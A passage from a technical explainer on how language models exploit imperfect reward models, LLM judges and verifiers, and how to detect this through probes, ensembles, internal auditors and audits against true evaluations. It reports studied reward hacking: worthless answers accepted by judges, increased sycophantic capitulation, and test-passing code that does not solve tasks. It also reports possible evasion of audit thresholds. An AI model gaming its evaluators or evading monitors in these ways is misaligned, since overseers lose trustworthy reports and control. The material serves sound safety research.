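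The researchers also nearly raised a false alarm about an LLM judge. Early in training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. The formal probes suggested it would not, with a selection error of 0.090 and a signed error of −0.067, and the trained model reached 0.865, about as good as with the exact verifier. Rejecting the judge because of its generous early scores would have meant discarding a usable evaluator.

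The sign of the error evidently depends on which candidates the user tests, so it is worth recording for each type of candidate. If an evaluator scores a concise answer 0.6 when it deserves 0.9, and a padded answer 0.8 when it deserves 0.5, the signed error averages zero even though the two answers are ranked in the wrong order. Probing also misses any flaw that the tester didn't think of.

### Predicting which weakness training will find

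Probing may turn up more weaknesses than anyone has time to fix. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a language model would exploit first. They studied 14 known kinds of worthless answer that LLM judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to maths problems. For each kind, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two rates is the exposure. If 2% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 answers rewards about three answers of that kind.

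The language model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose two weaknesses so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates, and exposure gave the right prediction every time. It was also right in three of four runs where they blocked one kind of answer by rule. The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but the language model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run for the other judge.

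Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer's reward with those of seven other answers to the same problem. An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, but only 0.7 when it accepts 65%. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore has a much larger effect on training when the problem is one the model rarely solves.

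These predictions depend on conditions the researchers created. The untrained model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for training to discover them, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples. All runs used one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also can't predict weaknesses outside the 14 kinds, and it predicts only the first one exploited. In several runs, another kind of worthless answer took over later because the judge accepted it more often. Blocking the kind that had dominated an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. A false alarm does little harm, perhaps leading to an unnecessary rule, but fixing only the top-ranked weakness doesn't add much safety.

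The same product is useful for best-of-n. If 1% of answers contain a flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, then 0.6% of answers are both flawed and accepted, and a pool of 100 has a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

### Comparing the search score with a second evaluator

During a search, the user can score some of the leading candidates with a second evaluator that isn't used for selection. If the first evaluator's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the search may be exploiting errors that only the first evaluator makes.

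In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues ran this check by splitting their human comparisons in half and training separate reward models on each half. They trained language models against the first set of reward models and scored the results with the second. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but the second eventually fell below the first in every run. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues caution that the experiments aren't conclusive, because both sets of reward models may fail in the same way.

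The second evaluator can only reveal errors it doesn't share with the first. In the earlier worked example, where quality and error both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected quality of 1.77, so the first evaluator over-predicts its quality by about 1.77. An equally accurate second evaluator with independent errors would score this candidate 1.77 on average, and the gap between the two scores would equal the over-prediction. If the evaluators share 80% of their error variance, the second score averages about 3.2 and the gap shrinks to 0.35, although the over-prediction is still 1.77.

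Reward models that differ only in their random seed share most of their errors. If answers with bullet points won too often in the training comparisons, by chance or because of labelling mistakes, two models trained on them will probably both overrate bullet points. A model trained on different comparisons won't learn that error. But if the labellers themselves overrate bullet points, models trained on separate halves of their data will both learn to do the same, and to expose the error you need different labellers or a different kind of evaluator.

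Renz and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of control on generated molecules in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, which describes failures that the usual performance measures miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) reports that Renz and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. One guided the search. The other two were controls, one trained on the same data with a different random seed and one trained on the other half of the data. As the search score rose, both control scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of its classifier, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

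Langevin and colleagues replied that the gap existed before the search began. They compared the classifiers on molecules that none of them had trained on. For one target, the molecules that the search classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half of the data. Across the three targets, this disagreement grew with the search classifier's score and reached about 0.3. The disagreement with the classifier that differed only in its seed didn't grow this way, which supports using different data.

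Their remedy is to compare the control score with the control scores of ordinary candidates that have the same search score. They used held-out molecules to estimate the range that should contain 95% of control scores, and the control scores during the search didn't drop below it. The large gap disappeared when they built classifiers that agreed on ordinary molecules and started the searches from similar molecules.

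In the worked example, ordinary candidates with a search score of 3.55 also average 1.77 on the second evaluator, so the winner's gap is normal. Stopping the search would be a mistake because larger pools still improve true quality. With the evaluator that has 100 small errors, however, adaptive search can raise an average candidate's score to 10 without making the candidate better. On a second evaluator with independent errors of the same size, ordinary candidates with a score of 10 would average 9, but the candidate found by adaptive search would score about 0.

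Langevin and colleagues' reply therefore mainly changes how to interpret the gap. A gap that also exists among ordinary candidates is a reason to lower the estimate of the winner's quality, but if it grows larger than it is among them, that is a reason to stop the search. The comparison with ordinary candidates is least reliable, and most needed, when the search reaches scores that few or none of them have. Langevin and colleagues also note that their result doesn't rule out exploitation.

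Agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that a result is good. Even when the control scores stayed close to the search score, some of the searches produced molecules that chemists would reject as drug candidates, with long sulphur chains and repeated rings. The check also makes both evaluators less accurate, even when nothing is wrong, because each is trained on only half the data. That loss matters with datasets as small as those Langevin and colleagues used, which had 667 and 842 molecules.

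### Disagreement within an ensemble

A user with several evaluators can track how much their scores for the same candidate differ. It is a warning sign if the evaluators disagree more about winning candidates than about ordinary ones. Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3, only because one model scored it much higher than the other four did.

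*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. It selected answers by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the example above, subtracting half the variance lowers the first answer's score to 1, so the second is selected.

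When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, selecting by the average in best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates eventually lowered true quality, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. So disagreement can be informative even when the models differ only in their seeds. However, Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so any errors it passed on to all five smaller models would count as correct.

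Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in their own ensembles shared errors. Ensembles built from separately pretrained language models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training, but neither kind eliminated exploitation. When every member overrates the same feature, disagreement stays low even as the search exploits that feature.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report similar limits in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They measured how often a language model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. The rate was 49.8% with training on the average of several reward models, and 47.6% when the reward model was retrained on answers that caused disagreement. Beigi and colleagues attribute these results to biases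 in the training data that all the reward models share.

A false alarm from an ensemble usually means that a candidate is unusual or hard to judge. Discarding every such candidate loses some of the search's best ones, so it's better to run true evaluations on these candidates.

### Unfamiliar candidates and changes in style

An evaluator is most likely to make mistakes on candidates unlike those it learned from. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) notes that the main papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback claim good performance for reward models only within the range of responses in their training data. To find such candidates, the user can represent each one by the reward model's internal activations and measure its distance to the nearest training examples. A winner that is further from the training examples than 99% of ordinary held-out candidates deserves a closer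 look.

Bai and colleagues found a warning sign that is even easier to check. They compared their trained model's scores with those of the reward model's training data. The scores were within the usual range on ordinary requests for help, but on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers they were at the extreme upper end, where there was little training data. Earlier versions of the model had responded to almost any sensitive topic with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

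A high score alone isn't a warning, because the highest-scoring of 1000 answers will typically be in the top 0.1% of ordinary answers even if the evaluator is perfect. An evaluator can also judge unfamiliar candidates correctly. Bai and colleagues' reward model gave clearly lower scores to harmful replies in a public collection of conversations that was probably quite different from its training data. Penalizing unfamiliarity, as in the pessimistic selection described earlier, can therefore discard new and better candidates, which are often the reason for searching. Familiarity isn't evidence of quality, since a familiar-looking candidate can still score well because of an evaluator error.

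Length, formatting and repeated phrases are also easy to track. In best-of-n, the right comparison is between each winner and a random candidate from the same pool. In training, it is between the current and original models' answers to the same prompts. Steady drift in a feature that shouldn't affect quality is suspicious.

Length is the most common choice, but it can mislead in both directions. In Beigi and colleagues' tests on summaries, reinforcement learning increased the average length from 142 to 341 tokens, but the longer summaries matched the reference texts slightly better, and a language model preferred them to the original model's summaries 56% of the time. Shortening them all to 142 tokens might have removed useful content.

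In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, explanation length was not a warning sign. Explanations got shorter as the model learned to exploit the sufficiency verifier, from 65 to 57 words in one run and from 68 to 58 in the other, but they also got shorter with the exact verifier. The number of cited features rose with the sufficiency verifier, from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, and fell with the exact one. Probes had already shown that the sufficiency verifier couldn't detect padding with extra features. By probing a verifier before a run, the user can therefore learn what to count during it.

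### Reusing a hidden test set safely

A second evaluator or a hidden test set becomes less trustworthy as the user consults it more often, because each result can influence the next step of the search. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to slow this. The user keeps an open sample and a hidden sample. For each question about an average, such as a model's accuracy, a program computes the answer on both. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, the program returns the open sample's answer. Otherwise, it returns the hidden sample's answer with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

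For example, suppose each sample has 1,000 maths problems with known answers, and the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model gets 84% right on the open problems and 83% on the hidden ones, the program returns 84%, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden problems. If a later version gets 91% and 83%, the program returns roughly 83%, and the user learns that the gain came from overfitting to the open problems. With samples of this size, chance differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a much lower threshold would cause frequent false alarms, each of which uses up part of the budget and reveals something about the hidden sample.

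Like AIRA₂'s hidden data, this method protects against overfitting to one sample of problems, but not against the errors of an evaluator that scores both the search sample and the hidden one. The hidden sample therefore needs true evaluations, or at least an evaluator with different errors. This works well for problems with known answers, because a program can check any new solution. For essays, only the prompts can be reused, because somebody has to judge the new text that each version of the model writes.

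### Detectors that look inside the models

Beigi and colleagues trained a small network, the auditor, to recognize exploitation of a reward model. It uses the reward model's activations just before the final score to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. Its training data combines answers that people preferred, as good examples, with answers from a second language model, the hacker, as bad ones. The hacker is trained to get high scores from the reward model without being caught by the auditor.

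Some of the hacker's answers may be good, so each gets a suspicion score of (1 − C) × G. G is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. If the hacker's answer scores 7, the preferred answer 3 and the rejected answer 1, G is (7 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 2. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the hacker's answer in activation space matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 1.6. The auditor trains on the answers with the highest scores.

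Beigi and colleagues then took 500 genuine and 500 exploiting answers, all with high scores from the reward model.

| Evaluator | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploiting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations thus seem to contain information about exploitation that is missing from its final score. But the genuine answers came from the preference data and the exploiting ones from the hacker, so the auditor may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. A harder test would use genuine and exploiting answers from the same model.

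Beigi and colleagues tested how well auditors detect exploits that weren't in their training data. They trained separate auditors on answers that gave in to the user, overlong summaries, and programs that passed visible tests without solving the task. They report AUC, the chance that an auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploiting one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Auditors transferred well between giving in to the user and overlong summaries, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when only the training exploits or only the test exploits involved programs, compared with 0.84 for an auditor trained and tested on programs. An auditor is therefore unlikely to be reliable against a very different kind of exploit, so a low alarm rate doesn't mean that there are no exploits.

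False alarms do more harm when exploitation is rare. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 6% of genuine answers and misses 8% of exploiting ones. If 1% of winning answers are exploiting, only 13% of the auditor's flags are right, and discarding every flagged answer would mostly remove genuine ones. Late in a bad run, exploitation may be so common that nearly all flags are right. Among the high-scoring programs that Beigi and colleagues examined, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine.

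Another detection method is to question the language model during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests. At intervals, they showed each model a program and asked whether the program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what the tests failed to check. Two LLM judges graded the replies. The models got better at all three questions before exploitation became common, and high grades predicted later exploitation even when little was yet visible.

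This check doesn't help in best-of-n with a fixed model, because the model doesn't change during the search. In training, a high grade may only mean that the model has learned a lot about its tests, which can also help it write correct programs. Stopping on a high grade alone could end a healthy run, so it's better treated as a reason to inspect more answers.

### Why a detector shouldn't also select

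It is tempting to build a good detector into the search. Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the auditor's probability. With a power of 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. This cut the rate at which the model gave in to users from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning. (The multiplication needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If a Bradley-Terry score happened to be negative, shrinking it towards zero would increase the reward.)

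Once the detector influences selection, though, its errors affect which candidates win, too. In the worked example, selecting the best of 100 by one evaluator gives an average quality of 1.77, and an independent second evaluator also scores the winners at 1.77 on average. Selecting by the average of both evaluators improves quality to 2.05, but both now score the winner at about 3.07, which is about 1.02 too high. The gap between them therefore averages zero, so it no longer shows the user that the winner's score is inflated.

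Adaptive search makes this worse because it can also find the detector's weaknesses. When Beigi, Jin and Huang blocked some ways of exploiting their tests, the models switched to the others. Beigi and colleagues argue that their auditor can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it. That makes the auditor a stronger part of the reward, but its own verdicts can't show whether a model has since learned to evade it.

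A detector used only to decide when to stop still influences the result somewhat. Stopping at the first clear drop in its score has little influence, but saving 20 versions of a model and keeping the one it scores highest is best-of-20 selection on the second evaluator. A user with two good detectors can use one to improve the search and keep the other out of every decision until the end.

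## Checking the winners against true evaluations

Even a detector that isn't used in any decision until the end can share the evaluator's errors. Only true evaluations show how good the winners are, so the user has to decide how many winners to evaluate this way.

### How to audit winners

An audit repeats the real selection many times and measures what comes out:

1. Write down the evaluator's version, the generator and its settings, the kind of prompts, the selection rule and n.
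2. Define a failure before seeing any results. On a 10-point scale, a winner might fail if its calibrated score is more than 1 point above the expert's grade.
3. Draw fresh prompts at random. For each one, generate a pool and pick the winner exactly as in normal use.
4. Send only the winners for true evaluation, without their scores.
5. Count the failures and compute an upper confidence limit for the failure rate.

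If none of m winners fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). At that rate, m successes in a row would have a 5% chance. With 59 winners the limit is just under 5%, and with 299 it is just under 1%.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, used this formula to audit reward functions for language models that search for documents and cite them. They edited logged answers to 593 questions so that the answers cited passages the model had never retrieved. With a repaired reward function, no edited answer scored as high as the original, so the formula gave an upper limit of 0.50% on the trick's success rate. They counted by question because answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, and for the same reason ten winners from one prompt don't count as ten tests.

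Allowing no failures means rejecting many good evaluators. One that fails on only 1% of winners has a 45% chance of at least one failure among 59. A larger audit can allow a failure or two:

| Failures allowed | Winners needed to show a rate below 5% | Winners needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an evaluator with a 1% failure rate passes the 5% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
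| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The limit is valid only if the user chooses a row before starting, rather than adding winners until the result looks good. Repeated audits cause a similar problem. An evaluator that fails on 5% of winners has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-winner audit. If someone audits ten such evaluators, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes.

### Why random candidates mislead

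The 98% evaluator described earlier always gives its highest scores to the faulty 1% of candidates, so at n = 100 they make up 63% of winners. Someone who tests 59 random candidates has a 55% chance of finding no fault, and would then report a failure rate below 5%. That's true of random candidates, but the user sees only winners, and about 37 of 59 winners would be faulty.

To show from random candidates that at most 1% of winners fail, the user would have to show that the fault affects at most 0.01% of candidates. That takes about 30,000 true evaluations without a failure, compared with 299 for an audit of winners. Both methods generate about 30,000 candidates, but the audit runs a true evaluation on only one in a hundred.

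A random sample can also make a good evaluator look bad. Ma and Zhao prove that if a surrogate over-predicts a share p of candidates by more than the tolerance, it over-predicts at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of its winners, where each winner is chosen from n candidates. The actual share can be anywhere from zero to that limit, depending on how often over-predicted candidates win. One of their surrogates over-predicted none of its winners at n = 100, but it over-predicted 4.8% of random candidates, so it would have fallen far short of the random-sample standard for a 1% failure rate.

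### Similar surrogates with opposite results

Ma and Zhao experimented on three tasks where they knew every candidate's true value. The candidates were 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model, 576 settings of a support-vector classifier, and the 15,625 neural-network designs in NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark. They counted a winner as a failure if the surrogate's prediction exceeded its true value by more than 5% of the range of true values or, for the network designs, by more than 2 points of accuracy.

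The two similar linear surrogates described earlier, one of which never over-predicted its winner at n = 1000 while the other always did, came from the classifier task. A similar split appeared on the gradient-boosting task. Ten linear surrogates fitted in the same way all over-predicted roughly 30% of random candidates, but at n = 1000 four of them over-predicted more than 97% of winners, five less than 1%, and one 13%. On the network designs, the linear surrogate over-predicted 95% of winners at n = 100 and all of them at n = 1000.

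Training surrogates to predict on the low side didn't reliably prevent over-prediction either. Two surrogates trained this way, again for the classifier, over-predicted 9.0% and 11.6% of random candidates. The first caused no problems in use, but the second over-predicted 30% of its winners at n = 100. A passed audit therefore applies only to the trained evaluator that was audited, and a new one trained in the same way needs its own audit.

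Ma and Zhao also looked for signs that would identify bad surrogates without true evaluations. For linear surrogates, a good sign was how far the winner's predicted value exceeded the highest value in the training data. This excess was larger for a bad surrogate than for a good one 99.6% of the time. None of the four signs they tried worked for gradient-boosting surrogates, but the test was weak because only 7 of the 60 surrogates were bad.

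### Comparing evaluators by their winners

So far, a failure has meant that the winner is worse than its score suggests. The user may also want to know the regret, which is how far the winner falls short of the best candidate in its pool. Ma and Zhao estimate this with a test that takes two true evaluations per round. They draw a pool, use the surrogate to pick a winner, draw one fresh candidate from outside the pool, and check whether the fresh candidate is truly better than the winner by more than the tolerance. If this happens often, the surrogate is selecting badly.

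They fitted 432 surrogates, using six types of model and training sets of different sizes. Half of the training sets were random samples, and the rest came only from the worse half of the candidates. For each surrogate they measured the actual regret at n = 100. The table shows the rank correlation between each of four measures and that regret.

| Task and training data | Winner against newcomer, many rounds | Winner against newcomer, 120 rounds | Misordered random pairs | R² |
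|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Classifier, random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Classifier, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Network designs, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Network designs, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

R² was a fair guide on the two tasks with a few numerical settings and a poor one on the network designs. The user could not have known from R² alone which case applied. The newcomer test was the best measure in every row, even with 120 rounds (240 true evaluations).

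The test's correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 are less surprising than they look because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, it runs the same selection that produces the regret. The useful finding is that a practical number of rounds captures most of the information. The paper is a preprint, and all three of its tasks are tables of finished training runs, where exact true values can be looked up without running a new evaluation. None of the 432 surrogates was a reward model or an LLM judge.

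### What it costs to show that the winner is nearly the best

A good result on the newcomer test can also support a guarantee, but this takes many true evaluations. Suppose a newcomer beats the winner by more than the tolerance with probability q. Each losing candidate in a pool of n is in the same position as a newcomer facing the winner of the others, so the chance that any of them was better than the winner by more than the tolerance is at most n × q.

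To show that this happens in at most 10% of pools of 100, we have to show that q is below 0.1%. That takes 2,995 rounds in which the newcomer never wins, or 5,990 true evaluations. By comparison, checking 29 winners and finding no failures is enough to show that at most 10% of winners are worse than their scores suggest.

Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can avoid this growth in the number of true evaluations. Suppose the evaluator gives low scores to half of all candidates, and that half is made up of 250 groups, each containing 0.2% of all candidates. If every candidate is equally good, the evaluator's choices do no harm. If one of the groups is excellent, 18% of pools of 100 contain an excellent candidate that the evaluator passes over. Only a true evaluation of a member of that group can distinguish the two cases, and nothing indicates which group to try. In this example, an audit that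 reliably catches the bad case and passes the harmless one at least half the time needs an average of at least 112 true evaluations. In general, the minimum grows in proportion to n divided by the failure rate that the user wants to rule out.

The number of true evaluations the newcomer test needs grows at this rate too, so Ma and Zhao call the test optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In practice, though, another method needs fewer. Someone who tests every candidate in 29 pools of 100, and finds that each pool's winner is close enough to its best candidate, gets the same 10% guarantee from 2,900 true evaluations.

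Testing whole pools also avoids another weakness of the newcomer test. Even a perfect surrogate can fail that test, because a newcomer is sometimes better than everything in the pool. With no tolerance and n = 100, this happens about 1% of the time, so n × q is about 1 and the test guarantees nothing. In one artificial task with several nearly equal peaks, n × q stayed around 0.73 for a perfect surrogate with a tolerance of 5%. Ma and Zhao note that the test becomes sharper if it counts only newcomers that the surrogate scored below the winner, since a perfect surrogate never scores a better candidate lower.

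Most users don't need this guarantee. If the winner is good enough, it hardly matters that a better candidate was in the pool.

### A floor for the winner's true quality

A guarantee that needs fewer true evaluations sets a floor for the winner's true value. Ma and Zhao draw 120 pools of 100 candidates, measure the 120 winners, and use the 12th-lowest true value as the floor. They prove that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. An exact binomial calculation lowers the 20% to about 15%. The guarantee holds however bad the surrogate is, because the floor depends only on measured values, but a bad surrogate produces a low floor.

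The lower bounds described earlier, called conformal floors, failed for up to 99% of winners. They come from conformal prediction, a standard method that uses errors on a labelled sample to set a bound for new cases. By comparison, only 4% to 15% of winners fell below the audited floors across the same 16 combinations of task, surrogate and training data.

In the six combinations where the conformal floor also held for winners, the audited floor was higher on average, at the 84th percentile of all candidates compared with the 68th for the conformal floor. The audited floors therefore weren't safer merely because they were lower.

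### When an audit expires

An audit applies to one evaluator, one generator and one pool size. If any of these changes, its result may no longer hold. Ma and Zhao tested two kinds of change on the network designs.

First they changed the measure of quality by training and auditing surrogates on the designs' accuracy on one set of images, then using the same surrogates to pick designs for two harder sets. The old floors no longer applied because accuracy on the new images was at a different level. Each time, another 120 true evaluations gave a new floor, and all 24 new floors held. The surrogates' overall rank correlation with true accuracy was between about 0.6 and 0.7 both before and after the change, so it would not have revealed the change.

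Then they changed the generator by mixing in more designs from the weakest third. In theory, even a 3% shift in the distribution can invalidate a floor at n = 100, because each of the hundred candidates may be affected. In practice, the old floors held until the shift reached about 20%, probably because weak designs rarely win. After a shift of 39%, up to 27% of winners fell below the old floor. New audits restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

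Users can't normally measure such a shift, so it's safer to repeat the audit after any known change than to guess whether the old one still holds. Moving from n = 100 to n = 1000 counts as a change too, because the winners' scores can then fall in a range that the audit barely covered.

### Scores may propose, but only true evaluations certify

Ma and Zhao's main rule is that a search can use scores freely to choose what to try next, but anything the user reports as a result must be based on true evaluations. The search can use a biased evaluator, or even train a model on its own predictions, but it can't permanently rule out a candidate, declare a winner proven or report the winner's quality based on a prediction. A bad evaluator can waste true evaluations, but if the search follows this rule and uses valid confidence intervals, its conclusions are as reliable as those intervals, however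 bad the evaluator is.

Suppose two candidates, A and B, have true values of 0 and 10, but the evaluator predicts 10 for A and 0 for B. A program breaks the rule by recording each prediction as if it were a measurement. It queries the evaluator again in every round and gives the average of k recorded values a margin of 10/√k. After five rounds the margin is 4.5, so the program puts A between 5.5 and 14.5 and B between −4.5 and 4.5. The intervals don't overlap, so the program concludes that A is better without having run a single experiment. The margin shrank only because the program counted repeated predictions from the same model as new measurements. The same failure can occur in reinforcement learning if a program stores returns predicted by a model alongside returns from real episodes.

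The rule allows some uses of scores in a final estimate. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses true evaluations to correct the scores, so it never treats them as measurements.

Ma and Zhao searched the gradient-boosting task in several ways, always recommending the best candidate they had measured. With a good surrogate choosing what to measure, the search reached a target quality after 94 true evaluations, compared with 204 for random choices. A surrogate trained on the worse half of the candidates made the search slower than random choice for most of its 340 evaluations, but the values the search reported were still true measurements. When they trusted that surrogate without measuring anything, it over-predicted the quality of its choice, which was worse than the best candidate by 38% of the whole range.

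Proving that a candidate is the best takes far more true evaluations than measuring its score. On the same task, with noisy measurements, it took an average of 480,555 true evaluations to prove that a setting was within 5% of the best, because about 8% of the settings were that close to the top and the search had to separate them. Usually it's enough to report a candidate's measured score, such as 0.41, without claiming that it is the best of the 1,152.

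Ma and Zhao give an example from materials science. An autonomous laboratory, guided by a model's rankings, was reported to have made dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. Experts had to examine the actual top picks to discover this, because better accuracy figures for the model wouldn't have exposed it.

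### Ranking first, then verifying

When a true evaluation gives a clear pass or fail, the user can rank candidates by score and verify them from the top until one passes. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out how to divide a budget between generating and verifying candidates.

Let c be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, v the cost of verifying one, and h(r) the chance that a candidate with score r passes. If the user knew h and the distribution of scores, the cheapest rule would be to verify a candidate whenever h(r) exceeds a threshold τ, chosen so that

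v × average of max(h(r) − τ, 0) = τ × c

The expected total cost is then v/τ. Suppose c = 1, v = 10, and 10% of candidates get a high score. High-scoring candidates pass half the time, and the rest pass 1% of the time. The equation becomes 10 × 0.1 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is 0.25 and the expected cost is 40, compared with about 186 if every candidate were verified.

In reality the user knows neither h nor the distribution, and both differ from prompt to prompt. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, starts with a small budget and roughly doubles it each round. It draws new candidates, adds them to the ones it hasn't verified yet, ranks them all, and verifies the highest-scoring ones, stopping as soon as one passes.

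ADAP assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. This monotonicity assumption is weaker than the condition for safe selection given earlier, because it allows a bad candidate to outscore a good one. Under this assumption, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal rule in the worst case, but the actual results were much better. In tests with v = 10c, ADAP cost about three times as much on competition maths as the cheapest successful budget chosen in hindsight, and about four times as much on programming problems. A fixed budget that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on maths and 5.5 times as much on programming. With the same average cost as ADAP, the best fixed budget found a correct answer in 74% of maths trials and 88% of programming trials.

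Some such assumption is necessary. If correct answers could have any score, someone who knew the right score would verify only the candidates with that score, while everyone else would have to guess which ones to verify. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without any assumption about h, every method has cases in which it costs at least v/(4c) times as much as the ideal rule. That's 2.5 times as much when verification costs ten times as much as generation, and 250 times when it costs a thousand times as much, as it might with a human expert.

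The 98% evaluator violates monotonicity because its highest-scoring answers are the faulty ones. ADAP would verify those answers first, wasting about one verification per 100 candidates, but unlike best-of-n, it would never return any of them.

ADAP still has to verify many answers, on average 155 of the 274 it generated for maths problems. That is fine when a program compares final answers, but not when a human expert has to check them. The tests also left out problems that the language model never solved. ADAP would never stop on such a problem, so a real system needs a limit on how many answers it tries.

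If the true evaluation is a number rather than a pass or fail, the user can measure the winner of each pool and keep the good ones. On the network designs, Ma and Zhao found a design in the top 1% for about every four winners they measured at n = 100, while random testing takes 100 measurements per success. Random testing would need about six times as many measurements to find 25 such designs and fourteen times as many to find 100, even after counting the 200 measurements used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. A smarter search that used only true evaluations would probably narrow the gap.

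Measuring several candidates and reporting the highest result brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. If ten finalists are equally good and the laboratory's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest measurement will be about 0.3 too high on average. Measuring the chosen candidate again and reporting the new result removes this bias.

### How often to audit during training

In reinforcement learning, true evaluations can also correct the reward during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to check many answers and penalize over-prediction mildly, or to check few and penalize it severely. The question comes from the economics of crime, where one classic model predicts that only the expected fine matters.

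A 1.7-billion-parameter language model was trained against a small reward model, with the average of two larger reward models used as true quality. Answers that were not audited kept their ordinary score. An audited answer received its true quality as its reward, minus a penalty if the over-prediction exceeded a tolerance. The penalty was the excess multiplied by a penalty rate, so an excess of 0.5 took away 25 points at a rate of 50 and 2.5 points at a rate of 5. The three main plans had the same expected penalty. LLM judges from another model family then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model.

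| Audit plan | Share of answers audited | Fine rate | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Medium | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| No fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because an occasional large penalty lets a few answers dominate a training step. Rare severe audits did reduce over-prediction, the share of the score gain that true quality didn't match, from 41% to 20%, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers.

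The targeted plan audited an answer whenever the reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. For the same number of audits, this plan may have a small advantage over random auditing. Wang and colleagues say the two were equally efficient, because the targeted plan and the medium random plan raised the win rate by about the same amount per thousand audits. But the random plan used fewer audits, and returns diminish quickly, so the comparison favors it. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added only half a point to the win rate.

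The disadvantage of auditing answers above a threshold is that the language model can learn to stay below it. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method that economists use to detect tax avoidance. Just under the threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. The share of audited answers also rose during training, from a planned 5% to 8.2%, whereas large-scale evasion would tend to lower it.

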